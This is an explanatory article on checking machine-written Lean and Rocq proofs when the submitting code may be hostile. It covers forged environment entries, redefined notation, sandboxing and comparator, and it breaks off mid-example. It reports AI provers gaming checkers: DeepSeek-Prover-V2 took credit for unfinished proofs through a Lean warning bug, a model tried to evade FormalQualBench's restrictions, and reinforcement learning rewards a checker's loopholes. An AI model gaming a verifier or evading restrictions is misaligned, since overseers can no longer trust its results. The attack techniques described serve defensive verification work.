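In 2013, Beta Ziliani and colleagues introduced Mtac, in which tactics are terms of Rocq's logic. Kaiser, Ziliani and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mtac2* that a tactic of type `M A` may fail or run forever, but if it succeeds, it returns a term of type `A`. If `A` is a statement, that term is a proof of it.

Tactics written in Mtac couldn't work backwards from a goal to subgoals, as most tactics do. Its successor, Mtac2, adds a type for tactics that return a proof of a given proposition along with a list of goals still open. Kaiser and colleagues demonstrate it on a small solver for tautologies. To prove Q1 ∧ Q2, the solver calls itself on each half and combines the results. If the solver's code supplies a proof of Q2 where one of Q1 belongs, omits one of the proofs or passes a third, Rocq rejects the definition. The types allow the solver to leave a subgoal for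 the user, so a well-typed solver may still prove very little.

A larger test came from the Iris Proof Mode, a Rocq library for proving programs correct. One of its tactics, `wp_pure`, carries out a single step of a program inside a proof, such as replacing 4 + 4 with 8. It applies a lemma with three hypotheses and runs a follow-up tactic on each. The original is in Ltac, Rocq's untyped tactic language, so the author could choose a lemma that didn't fit the goal, or give it arguments of the wrong type, and find out only when the tactic ran. Even then the cause could be hard to see, because the tactic tries one part of the program after another until something works, and an error in its own code made it move on to the next part.

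In the Mtac2 version, the type checker catches a mismatched lemma or argument as soon as the author defines the tactic. It helps less with the follow-up tactics, because two of the three have types that let them attempt any goal. Kaiser and colleagues fixed the confusing retries by using separate exceptions for "try the next part" and real failure, a change that has little to do with types. The tactics they moved to Mtac2 were often slower than the originals, sometimes by a factor of five, although a later version beat Ltac on a more specialized benchmark. Rocq Prover's *package coq-mtac2* (2025) lists an October 2025 release for version 9.0, but no other package that uses it.

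Mtac's types don't amount to proof. To prove that P implies Q, a tactic temporarily assumes P, using an Mtac operation that supplies an imaginary proof x of P. A tactic that uses this operation to assume False and then returns x has the type `M False`. Mtac's interpreter catches this at run time by checking that x doesn't escape from the part of the tactic that introduced it. The types also don't ensure that recursive functions in the finished proof terminate, and a function that calls itself forever could appear to prove False.

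In Mtac2, anyone can construct an element of `M A` for any A, including False, because `M` is a trivial data type whose only constructor provides one. This is harmless because the element contains no proof. Getting a proof requires running the tactic, and the interpreter raises an exception on any term that isn't one of Mtac's operations. Even a serious bug in the interpreter shouldn't make Rocq accept a false theorem, since Rocq's kernel still checks the resulting proof term.

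### Accepting a result without its proof

Antonis Stampoulis and Zhong Shao designed VeriML so that a tactic's type could replace some of the kernel's proof checking. *VeriML* (2010) places a logic similar to Rocq's inside a general-purpose, ML-style programming language. As in Mtac, a tactic's type specifies what the tactic proves.

Stampoulis and Shao (2012), in *Static and user-extensible proof checking*, object to the fixed rules by which proof assistants compare statements. Lean's kernel checks n + 0 = n automatically, but users have to prove 0 + n = n as a lemma. A proof that treats 0 + n as n has to cite this lemma, and large proofs contain many such details. Lean users can write tactics that insert the lemma, but they can't extend the kernel to check the equality automatically. If they could, a mistake in their code would be a soundness bug.

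In VeriML, users can extend this comparison by writing a function whose type is "given two terms, return a proof that they are equal, or fail". The system then uses the function for background reasoning in later proofs. For example, a function that proves 0 + n equal to n could handle every step that needs this fact, without the user writing it out. The type checker would reject a function that also treated n + 1 as equal to n, because the function would have to return a proof of that equality and none exists.

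Once the type checker has accepted the function, its type guarantees that any answer it returns has a valid proof, so the system can run the function without constructing that proof. The system still has to run the function, because a function that loops forever can have any type, including one whose result would be a proof of False, but proves nothing because it never returns.

An LCF system doesn't store proofs either, but its kernel performs every inference before discarding it. Paulson stresses that the theorem type in LCF has "absolutely nothing to do with" the correspondence between propositions and types. VeriML's types contain the propositions, so it can skip inferences that an LCF kernel would have to perform.

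The trusted computing base therefore grows to include VeriML's type checker and everything that runs the tactic. According to Stampoulis, version 0.5 translates VeriML programs into ML, so the translator and the ML compiler must be trusted too. The extended version of the 2012 paper gives the full typing rules and detailed proofs about them. Those proofs concern the design of the language, so a programming error in the type checker or the translator could still produce a false theorem.

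Getting round a type would also be far more serious here than in Qq or Mtac2. If a program could relabel an arbitrary value as a proof that n + 1 = n, and the system had skipped the proof, no later check would expose it. Users can avoid this risk by having VeriML build the proof after all and checking it separately, at the cost of the time and memory they had hoped to save. (Another way to skip proofs is to prove a procedure correct once, inside the logic, and then run it.)

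### Letting an AI write only a sketch

Qq doesn't restrict an AI system that can write ordinary Lean code, since the system can use `Expr` directly. A stricter design lets the AI write only in a small typed language, and a trusted program turns what the AI writes into statements to prove.

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) proposes a system of this sort. A language model writes a proof sketch made up of nodes. Each node contains the formula to prove, one of four methods (rewriting, splitting into cases, induction or contradiction), the facts it relies on, and typed holes for the missing parts. A trusted kernel then uses fixed rules to expand each node into proof obligations.

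Suppose the theorem is that |x| ≥ 0 for every integer x, and the model splits on whether x ≥ 0. The kernel generates one obligation to prove |x| ≥ 0 assuming x ≥ 0, and another to prove it assuming x is negative. The model cannot leave out the second case, because it doesn't write the obligations.

The kernel tries to prove each obligation with its own inference rules or passes it to an external solver, which must return a certificate, data that lets a simpler program confirm the solver's answer. If an obligation fails, the kernel reports the node and the kind of failure, such as a missing lemma or an invalid rewrite. The model then revises only that node, and the kernel reuses its stored results for the other nodes. After a set number of failed repairs, the system rejects the theorem.

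A sketch is data, so the system never has to run a program that the model wrote. A bad sketch can waste time, but it can't open a file. This protection lasts only while the model can't change the program that expands the sketches. A coding agent with write access to that program could make the rule for case splits generate only the first obligation. It could then "prove" that every integer x satisfies x ≥ 0 with a well-typed sketch that splits on whether x ≥ 0. Types can limit what an AI produces, or what actions an agent takes, only if the AI can't change the program that enforces them.

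An accidental bug in the expansion rules would have the same effect as sabotage. Kommuru and colleagues put the expansion inside their kernel, so a missing case there is a soundness bug. In Lean, the kernel would reject an incomplete proof from a faulty elaborator. Kommuru and colleagues first describe the trusted base as the kernel, the certificate checker and the store of finished proofs, but later add the code that translates obligations for the solver, which they call a common source of subtle errors. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A translator that used ordinary integer subtraction could obtain a valid certificate that 2 − 3 is not 0.

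Kommuru and colleagues tested the system on three sets of problems in Lean: olympiad-style problems (miniF2F), theorems from Mathlib (LeanDojo) and undergraduate mathematics (ProofNet). They counted a problem as solved only if the kernel accepted a proof that could be replayed. They report these success rates, alongside those of three earlier AI provers:

| Problem set | ProofSketcher | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover | ReProver |
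|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 92.21% | 88.93% | 50.00% | 26.64% |
| LeanDojo | 58.25% | – | – | 51.20% |
| ProofNet | 44.62% | 37.10% | – | 13.98% |

These figures are weak evidence for the sketch language. Kommuru and colleagues don't name the language model they used or give the number of attempts that each system had. They also didn't have the same model write complete Lean proofs with the same number of attempts, so the higher scores could come from a better model or more attempts rather than from the sketches. On LeanDojo, they compare their system only with ReProver, the oldest of the three. The kernel they describe is for first-order logic with integer arithmetic, which is much less expressive than Lean's logic, and they don't explain how it handles problems stated in Lean. They report no attempts to get a false statement past the kernel, so the results don't test its soundness.

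## How can a proof be checked when the code that builds it may be hostile?

Unlike a proof sketch, which is only data, a Lean file submitted by an AI system is a program, and parts of it run before the kernel checks anything. Hostile code in the file can therefore change files on the machine, write a theorem into Lean's record of accepted theorems, or change what the symbols in the statement mean, all without having to get a bad proof past the kernel.

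### What the submitted code can reach

Lean processes a file from top to bottom, and a command near the top can change how Lean reads the rest. Opening a file in an editor runs any metaprograms in it, because the editor checks the file while the user reads it. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) compared this to the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread in 2000 when people opened an email attachment. In the same discussion, Niels Voss described a Lean file that alters the Lean installation, under the pretext of repairing it, so that Lean accepts certain proofs from then on. Rechecking those proofs with the same installation would not show that they are valid.

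*PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed how easily a metaprogram can write to the environment, Lean's record of accepted definitions and theorems. Its short example adds a claimed proof of False to the environment without sending it to the kernel. Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel, so it accepts any later theorem that cites the false proof. Kevin Buzzard, who was planning a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had Lean list the axioms behind such a theorem, and it listed none. He asked what he could say if someone accused him of cheating this way.

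Mario Carneiro, who develops the Lean4Lean checker, had known about this for some time. He didn't consider it a soundness bug, because the code bypasses the checker instead of getting it to accept an invalid proof. Lean 3 had no such gap, since it kept the environment in C++ and let other code change it only through a fixed set of operations, much as an LCF kernel protects its theorem type. In Lean 4 the environment is an ordinary Lean data structure. Some users wanted to restore the restriction so that every new entry would have to go through the kernel. Eric Wieser pointed out that leaving the gap open lets Lean reload saved work without checking it all again.

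A barrier inside Lean would not have been enough because, as Joachim Breitner pointed out, code with unrestricted access to the machine could replace the kernel. Carneiro concluded that people should think of a proof assistant as a "proof compiler", which turns source text into low-level proofs and leaves a small program in another process to check them.

Other proof assistants have similar weaknesses in different places. An Isabelle theory file can contain ML code, which Isabelle runs as it processes the file. The theorem type stops this code from creating unproved theorems, at least by ordinary means, but not from deleting the user's files. Rocq's tactic languages are more restricted, and Hu, in *Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*, guessed that Rocq's design rules out Limperg's trick. That is probably right for a submission made up only of proof scripts. But Rocq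 also loads plugins, compiled OCaml programs that run inside the Rocq process and can use all of OCaml, including the unsafe relabelling function. A reviewer can at least see whether a submission brings its own plugin, whereas any Lean file may contain a metaprogram. Rocq also comes with a separate program, `rocqchk`, that rechecks the statements and proofs in compiled files but ignores notation.

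### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's developers publish four checks, each stricter than the last. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the choice among them depends on whether the proof's author is honest or malicious. An honest author may make mistakes, including in tactics, but doesn't try to get round the system. A malicious author writes code to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. Lean's developers treat all unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if few AI systems mean any harm, because nobody has read the code.

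| Problem with the submission | First check that deals with it |
|---|---|
| The theorem's own proof has a gap | Editor's mark |
| An imported theorem has a gap | Axiom listing |
| The proof uses an axiom that the author added | Axiom listing |
| A metaprogram recorded a theorem that the kernel never checked | lean4checker |
| The code changed what the statement means | Comparator |
| The code attacks the machine during the build | Comparator |
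| The trusted copy of the statement is wrong | None |

The editor shows a pair of blue ticks beside a theorem when Lean can interpret the statement and the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This protects the user from a faulty tactic. But the ticks appear even if an imported theorem rests on `sorry`, so the user has to trust whoever wrote the imports.

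The axiom listing also covers imports. A user runs a command and checks that Lean lists only the three standard axioms. A gap anywhere in the chain of theorems shows up as an extra axiom, and so does native evaluation with `native_decide`. Since version 4.29.0, this tactic has added a separate axiom for each computation, so the reader can see what the compiled code is supposed to have shown. However, the listing does not detect Limperg's forged entry. Carneiro adds that a file can redefine the listing command, so a hostile author could make it print the axioms the reader expects.

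Kim Morrison had a prototype of the third check, lean4checker, within a day of Limperg's post. It reads the compiled files that Lean writes when it builds a project and sends the declarations in them to the kernel without running any metaprograms. The kernel then examines the forged entry for the first time and rejects it, because the stored term isn't a proof of False. With the option `--fresh`, lean4checker rechecks the imports too. The tool also catches bugs in Lean's bookkeeping, which has become more complicated now that Lean processes several proofs at once.

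lean4checker doesn't know which theorems the user expects. Rute notes that if a theorem has dropped out of the compiled file, lean4checker has nothing to object to. It also runs after the build, when an attack on the machine has already happened, and it doesn't validate the format of the compiled files, so an attacker could craft one to mislead it. Lean's developers recommend it for routine use on every change to a project, partly as a deterrent against simple attacks.

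### The statement on the screen

None of these three checks detects altered notation. In a two-line example from Rute, the first line makes Lean read the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication, and the second states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it with `rfl`.

Lean's elaborator follows the first line and turns the statement into Equal(mul(1, 0), 0). The kernel unfolds the definition of multiplication, computes that 1 × 0 is 0, and accepts the proof. The project builds without errors, lean4checker accepts it, and the axiom listing shows nothing unusual. If the user asks Lean to print the theorem, it prints 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is correct, since 1 × 0 = 0 is true.

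In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack separated the question of whether something is a correct formal proof, which a simple program can settle, from the question of whether it proves the statement the reader has in mind. Freek Wiedijk built on this in *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012), arguing that a proof assistant should be able to read back the formulas it prints and get the same formulas, and showing that several well-known systems could not. If a system fails this test, a user may take a true theorem on the screen for a false one.

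Rute's example shows why a test inside the submitted file isn't enough. In that file, Lean would parse the + in the printed text 1 + 0 = 0 as multiplication again, so the round trip would succeed. In a fresh file, Lean would parse it as addition.

Buzzard was not very worried about notation. He argued that people can inspect the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem because it is short, even if the proof runs to a million lines. Wieser replied that the line that changes the meaning of the plus sign could be anywhere in those million lines. Lean decides what the plus sign means by searching through declarations called instances. To be sure of a single symbol, a reader would have to follow the record of this search, which often runs to thousands of lines for advanced mathematics.

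Geoffrey Irving and Martin Dvořák found a way around this for Fermat's Last Theorem. A sceptic defines their own natural numbers, addition, multiplication and powers in a new file and uses them to state the theorem. The sceptic then proves that these operations correspond to Lean's, and derives the new theorem from the suspicious one. If the submission had changed the meaning of the plus sign, the derivation would fail. This works because Fermat's theorem needs few definitions. For a theorem about elliptic curves, the sceptic would have to rebuild a good part of Mathlib.

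### Comparator, step by step

The more general solution is to keep a trusted copy of the statement and have a program compare it with what the submission proved. Carneiro had already designed a proof system, Metamath Zero, on this principle. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems. When Rute (2025) asked about the design in *FRO's new verifier*, comparator's author, Henrik Böving, replied that the user should trust the statement file completely and assume that the submission is "arbitrarily evil".

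Suppose someone offers a prize for a proof that 1 + 0 = 0, and Rute's two-line file arrives. As *Comparator* describes it, the check goes like this:

1. The person offering the prize writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. A settings file gives the theorem's name and the permitted axioms, usually the three standard ones.
2. Comparator builds the challenge and then the submission, each in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. The submitted metaprograms run here. They can read any file that the user can read, but apart from device files they can write only to the project's build directory.
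3. A separate program, lean4export, reads each compiled file, also in a sandbox, and writes out its contents as text. The export lists names, statements, definitions and proof terms. It contains no code for comparator to run.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator looks up the theorem in both exports and compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on. The challenge says Equal(add(1, 0), 0) and the submission says Equal(mul(1, 0), 0), so comparator rejects the submission.
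5. If the statements had matched, comparator would have searched everything the proof depends on for axioms that are not on the list.
6. Finally, comparator sends the whole submission to Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, to nanoda, a second checker written independently in Rust.

An author might try to get past the fourth step by keeping the name `add` but changing its definition. The two statements would then look identical, but comparator would find that the definitions of `add` differ. Limperg's forged entry would pass this comparison if the author gave it the right statement, but the kernel would reject it in the last step.

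Exporting the proof to text also protects comparator from malicious compiled files. For speed, Lean loads compiled files straight into memory and follows the memory addresses in them, so an attacker who builds a file with bad addresses might take over the program that loads it. Böving explains that if comparator loaded such a file directly, the attacker might get it to print that it had accepted the proof. Instead, lean4export loads the file, so the attacker can at most take over lean4export, which can only send text to comparator. Comparator still compares the statements and runs the kernel on the proof, whatever that text contains.

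The kernel runs in comparator's process. Böving argues in the documentation that this is safe, because by then an attacker can at worst exploit a flaw that makes the kernel accept a bad proof, and the same flaw would work in a separate process. In October 2025 the comparison, the axiom check and the call to the kernel took 176 lines of code. The rest of comparator gets the submission to these steps safely.

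### What comparator takes for granted

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file, everything it imports, and the project's build settings are trustworthy. The user must also not have compiled the submission, or any other hostile file, on the same machine beforehand without protection, because that code may have edited the challenge file, and comparator would then check the wrong statement. The user also shouldn't run comparator from an administrator's account.

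The sandbox is harder to be sure of. Comparator originally used one called landrun, which relies on a security feature of Linux. The recommended command for running comparator adds a restriction to guard against a known vulnerability in landrun, until a fix arrives in Linux 7.1. The security notes for a benchmark by Lean's developers describe another weakness. On a system without the Linux feature, landrun runs the code with no sandbox and gives no warning. The benchmark's maintainers therefore ran a dummy submission before each real one. The dummy tried to write to several forbidden places, and they ran the real one only if every attempt failed.

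Users can avoid relying on the sandbox by building the submission on a different machine and copying only the compiled files to the trusted one. Comparator then skips the build and starts from the export. An attack during the build could damage only the machine that ran it.

The kernel also has to be correct. If the user turns on nanoda, a second kernel, at least one of the two has to be correct. Lean's kernel has not always been correct. Release 4.34.0 in September 2026 fixed three soundness issues in it that people had found with AI systems, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026).

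Comparing terms closes only part of Pollack's gap. Comparator guarantees that the submission proves the statement in the challenge file, but a person still has to read that file and understand it. The person now has to read perhaps ten lines written by somebody they trust, plus the library definitions those lines use, and can ignore the rest of the submission. Some independent checkers can also print a statement in raw form, ignoring any notation that the source file defines. (Whether the trusted statement says what its author meant is a separate problem.)

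Rute expects many challenge files to contain mistakes and many proofs to arrive with no challenge file, in which case somebody has to extract one from the finished proof. Böving warned that doing this automatically from an AI system's output "seems like an easy trap". If the submission has changed the plus sign and a program copies the resulting statement into the challenge file, the two will match and the comparison will miss the change.

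### SafeVerify and LeanParanoia

A programmer known as GasStationManager wrote a similar tool, *SafeVerify*, before comparator existed. It takes two compiled files, one with the trusted statements and one with the submission, replays both through the kernel, compares the statements, and allows only the three standard axioms. It would reject Rute's altered plus sign and Limperg's forged entry.

SafeVerify gives less protection than comparator in three respects. It replays the submitted file but not its imports, so it suits single-file submissions that import only a trusted library. It loads the compiled files without first converting them to text. It also leaves the build to the user, who is advised to run it in a sandbox.

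SafeVerify was also more flexible at first, because it let a submission fill in definitions as well as proofs. This has a side effect: if the trusted file leaves a function f open and defines a second function g in terms of f, SafeVerify counts g as unfinished too and lets the submission replace its definition. If g was supposed to measure how good f is, the author of the submission can choose the measure. GasStationManager's documentation warns about this and suggests passing f to g as an argument instead.

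Oliver Dressler's *LeanParanoia* doesn't use a trusted file. It replays the submission, inspects what the theorem depends on, and rejects source text that matches a list of suspicious patterns, such as commands that change notation locally. It could catch Rute's example because Dressler put that pattern on the list. A new trick might not match any pattern, but comparator would detect a changed statement regardless of how the submission changed it. Dressler says that his tool "cannot guarantee complete soundness" and recommends comparing the statement with a trusted one for important proofs.

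### What the strict checks cost

Comparator is slow for AI training. In October 2025 Böving timed it on a recent proof of an Erdős problem, and it took 20 seconds on one processor core because it also rechecks the library proofs. Buzzard had feared it would take an hour and thought 20 seconds was acceptable for a final verdict. But developers training an AI to prove theorems need a verdict on every attempt, and Böving guessed that they would want it within a second. Limperg pointed out that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a batch of proofs is being checked.

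One remedy is to treat every theorem from a trusted library as an axiom, so that the kernel can skip its proof. Böving refused to add this faster mode to comparator because he wanted "comparator accepted it" to have a single meaning. Rute answered that developers would then train their models against some weaker check and could unknowingly teach them to exploit its flaws. Both have a point, and the best compromise seems to be Voss's suggestion to give any fast version a different name.

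The comparison of statements can also reject correct work. Comparator requires the two terms to be written identically, so it would reject a proof of 4 = 4 if the challenge asked for 2 + 2 = 4, even though the kernel can calculate that the two statements are the same. Smaller differences can arise by accident. Wieser reports that the same text in two files can produce different terms, because Lean creates some helper definitions automatically and may give them different names. The team behind Seed-Prover, an AI prover, used a more lenient check that accepts statements equal by calculation. Thomas Zhu, a member of the team, reports that this check still wrongly rejected a few proofs, for instance when a standard line at the top of the file changed how Lean interpreted the statement. People had to inspect those proofs by hand.

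Only rough figures exist for how often strict checks reject a proof that Lean has compiled. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, ran SafeVerify on proofs that three AI systems had written for standard benchmarks:

| AI system | Compiled without gaps | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

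Native evaluation caused most of the failures. Some uses were harmless, such as running compiled code to confirm that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another case, the AI system settled an entire Putnam competition problem by having the computer count every possibility. Both theorems may be true, but the kernel has no proof term to check. Patel hadn't told the systems to avoid native evaluation and thought they could easily have done so. Opus's 31 rejected proofs therefore mostly reflect an unstated rule and are weak evidence about false rejections or cheating.

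Definitions cause a more basic difficulty. Many competition problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all numbers such that...". Comparator at first rejected any submission that filled in an answer, because the definition then differed from the one in the challenge. The challenge can now mark certain definitions as holes, and comparator checks their types and axioms but not their content. If the challenge requires a number called `large` and a proof that 37 < `large`, the answer 38 passes.

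Letting a submission fill in a definition opens a new way to cheat. Böving's documentation describes a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The expected answer is True or False, but a submission can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this because nothing in the challenge forbids it. The documentation therefore requires another reviewer, possibly a person, for every solution that fills in a definition. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks students' homework and confirms its verdicts with comparator, has a separate limit: it cannot grade exercises that ask for a new inductive type.

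Few people seem to have been using comparator at the end of 2025. In reply to Rute's *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), Boris Alexeev, who had worked on many Erdős problems with AI systems, said that he checked proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". The Seed-Prover team had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. These are only a few replies in one discussion, but they come from people whose AI-written proofs were attracting attention at the time.

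Some obstacles were practical. The sandbox ran only on Linux and had to be obtained from outside the Lean ecosystem. James Hanson got comparator to work only after he switched all the parts to an earlier version of Lean. The rule against compiling the submission beforehand also put Alexeev off, since he often worked on a proof for a long time before it was finished. Rute suggested keeping the challenge file somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running comparator on a fresh machine. He also thought comparator was worth using even if the user had already compiled the submission, because the attack that the rule guards against was probably beyond the AI systems of the time.

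Lean's developers have since made comparator easier to use. By autumn 2026, it came with Lean, along with the exporter and both checkers, in matching versions. Bubblewrap has replaced landrun as its sandbox, but users still have to install bubblewrap separately, and it also needs Linux. *Lean Eval*, the developers' benchmark of formal problems, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission, and it always requires both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept the proof.

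## What have AI systems found when they worked against proof checkers?

Limperg's forged theorem and Rute's altered plus sign are hand-written demonstrations of what a hostile author could do. AI systems have since produced real cases. In some, a model trying to get credit for a proof got past a check that nobody had asked it to attack. In others, people had a model search a checker for gaps. By the end of August 2026, such searches had led to proofs of False in Rocq, Lean's official kernel and two independent Lean checkers.

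### Credit for unfinished proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover from 2025, benefited from a bug in how Lean handled the `apply?` tactic. This tactic searches the library for a theorem that would help with the current goal and suggests it to the user. Because `apply?` doesn't finish the proof, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder, as it does for `sorry`, and normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

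Before Lean 4.20.0, the warning could fail to appear. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces this to a clash between the placeholder and universe levels, the ranks that Lean gives to types to prevent paradoxes like Russell's. Lean then reported success even though no theorem had gone through the kernel in the ordinary way. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed solutions relied on this, one for a problem in miniF2F and two for problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a competition for university students.

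The kernel worked correctly in this case, but Lean's messages were faulty, and evaluation software treated the absence of a warning as a proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator doesn't address this bug, because the bug operated below the level of tactics. That seems too pessimistic. Comparator ignores Lean's messages and checks the exported theorem and its axioms, so it should reject both a missing theorem and one with a placeholder in its proof.

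A later audit supports this view. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a search method with several AI provers and then examined the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. Some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's PutnamBench proofs had passed both the compiler and a scan for the word `sorry`, yet depended on the placeholder's axiom. The audit removed these numbers of proofs:

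| Attempts per problem | Independent attempts | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang give Lean 4.15.0 as their evaluation environment, which is older than the repair.

In their search, one model suggests intermediate steps in ordinary language, and the prover writes complete Lean proofs based on each suggestion. Each suggestion's score is the fraction of its proofs that compile plus a critic model's rating between 0 and 1. Most later attempts use the highest-scoring suggestions.

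Suppose the critic rates two suggestions at 0.5 each, and the prover attempts each one twice. Neither proof compiles for the first suggestion, so its score stays at 0.5. Both compile for the second, but only because of the bug, and its score rises to 1.5. The search then continues from the second suggestion, where the bug has already worked, and could multiply false successes even though the prover's weights stay fixed.

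Vamshi and Yang rightly don't claim that this explains their counts, because guided search also finds more proofs in general. With a different prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, it solved 26 of 659 PutnamBench problems within 32 attempts each, compared with 18 for independent attempts. A method that produces more proofs that compile may well produce more bad ones too, even if it doesn't favour them.

### Why training rewards a checker's mistakes

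When developers train a prover by reinforcement learning, they reward each proof that the checker accepts, whether or not it is valid. Let v be the probability that the model writes a valid proof, and e the probability that it writes an invalid one that the checker accepts. If each accepted proof gets a reward of 1, the average reward is v + e. Training pushes up this sum, but developers can't tell from the reward alone which term went up.

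The second term matters most on hard problems. In one common method, training takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for all attempts at the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's weight, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. A success has a weight of 1 if 16 of 32 attempts succeed, but about 5.6 if it is the only one. When a problem is beyond the model's ability, a lone success is quite likely to be false, and training reinforces it much more strongly than an ordinary valid proof.

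Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because training can only reinforce a loophole that some attempt has already hit. Training is a likely source of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's habit of writing `apply?`, but the finished proofs aren't enough to confirm this. The model could also have written it now and then because people who use Lean do.

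A faulty problem can have the same effect without any bug in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 faults that a machine could confirm. Many of the versions overlap, so the number of distinct faults is smaller. An early problem in a benchmark called CombiBench assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than N, although Lean could prove in one step that it did. A prover could derive False from these contradictory assumptions and finish without doing any combinatorics. The kernel is right to accept that proof, but a model that trains on such problems learns to look for contradictions in the question.

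Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers include the strictest available check in the training reward, rather than saving it for the final evaluation. The obstacle is again comparator's speed.

In FormalQualBench, a Lean benchmark from the company Math Inc. (May 2026), a coding model tried to evade the benchmark's restrictions, and a strict check called comparator detected the attempt. A weaker check might have counted the same behaviour as a success, and in a training run the model would then have received a reward for it.

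### An AI system searches for proofs of False

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

Claude had unequal expert hints across the systems, so these results don't establish a ranking with Lean's kernel at the top and Rocq at the bottom. A model that knows where to look may find more bugs in a well-built checker than a model without that knowledge finds in a worse one. The seven proofs do show that, in early 2026, a general-purpose model could break a mature proof assistant with some help.

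Rocq's guard checker, which makes sure that recursive functions terminate, has been one source of such proofs. The guard checker has to reject definitions like this one:

```
Fixpoint loop (n : nat) : False := loop n.
```

`Fixpoint` defines a recursive function, and this one would turn any natural number into a proof of False. The guard checker rejects it because `loop` calls itself on n again instead of on something smaller. The check gets harder when the recursive call passes through other functions.

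According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher-Order*, the guard checker did not follow the calls when a recursive function passed itself as an argument to another recursive function, though it did when the receiving function was an ordinary definition. A second VulnCheck advisory, *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, reports that when a function had several bodies that called one another, the guard checker checked only each body's calls to itself and missed the calls between bodies.

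VulnCheck, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding both bugs and lists only versions before 9.2.0 as affected. These may be among Claude's seven, though the credits alone don't establish that. Two more records from 24 August list version 9.2.0 itself as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) is again about the guard checker, and OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) is about the check on universe levels.

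### Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026

Claude failed to break Lean's official kernel, but soon afterwards, on 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in it. Patrick Hulin had discovered the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

The missing check was for leftover free variables in opaque declarations, whose values other proofs can't unfold. The kernel did look for them in definitions and theorems. To check the proof term `fun n => Eq.refl n`, the kernel creates a free variable x to stand for an arbitrary number, then confirms that `Eq.refl x` proves x = x. The variable has no meaning outside the function. If one survived in a finished proof, it would act as an assumption that nobody has to justify, and that assumption could be False.

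To exploit this bug, a malicious metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already has cruder options, such as Limperg's forgery, so the developers say the bug created no new way to attack Lean. The bug did not affect comparator.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. He had produced it with AI assistance, according to a postmortem by Lean's developers that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug it relied on was more serious, because it could also get past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

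The main release of 10 August lists twelve changes to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes five as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth as a fix for a possible soundness bug. The other six are precautions. Only two of the bugs, including the Collatz bug, survive Lean's export to text. These two therefore affect comparator, unless the user also turns on a checker like nanoda.

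The other concerned Prop, the universe level for statements. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must prevent programs from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise a program could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel failed to recognise that some complicated level expressions can simplify to Prop. The developers don't name the people or systems that found this one.

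OpenAI then reported three more bugs, which its employee Daniel Selsam found with the company's internal models. One was a faulty test for whether something is a statement, and nanoda also accepted the resulting proof. The other two were a cache that gave inconsistent answers and a counter that overflowed. The fixes first shipped in a patch release on 21 August and are also in the September release, 4.34.0.

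### A cache that changed the kernel's mind

The kernel constantly checks whether two terms are equal by computation, such as n + 0 and n. Its test never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. Repeating the test takes time, so the kernel stored each positive result.

It stored these answers as groups. Once it had found a equal to b, it put them in one group, and if it then found b equal to c, it added c. It would afterwards report a and c as equal because they were in the same group. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) gives an example that works like this:

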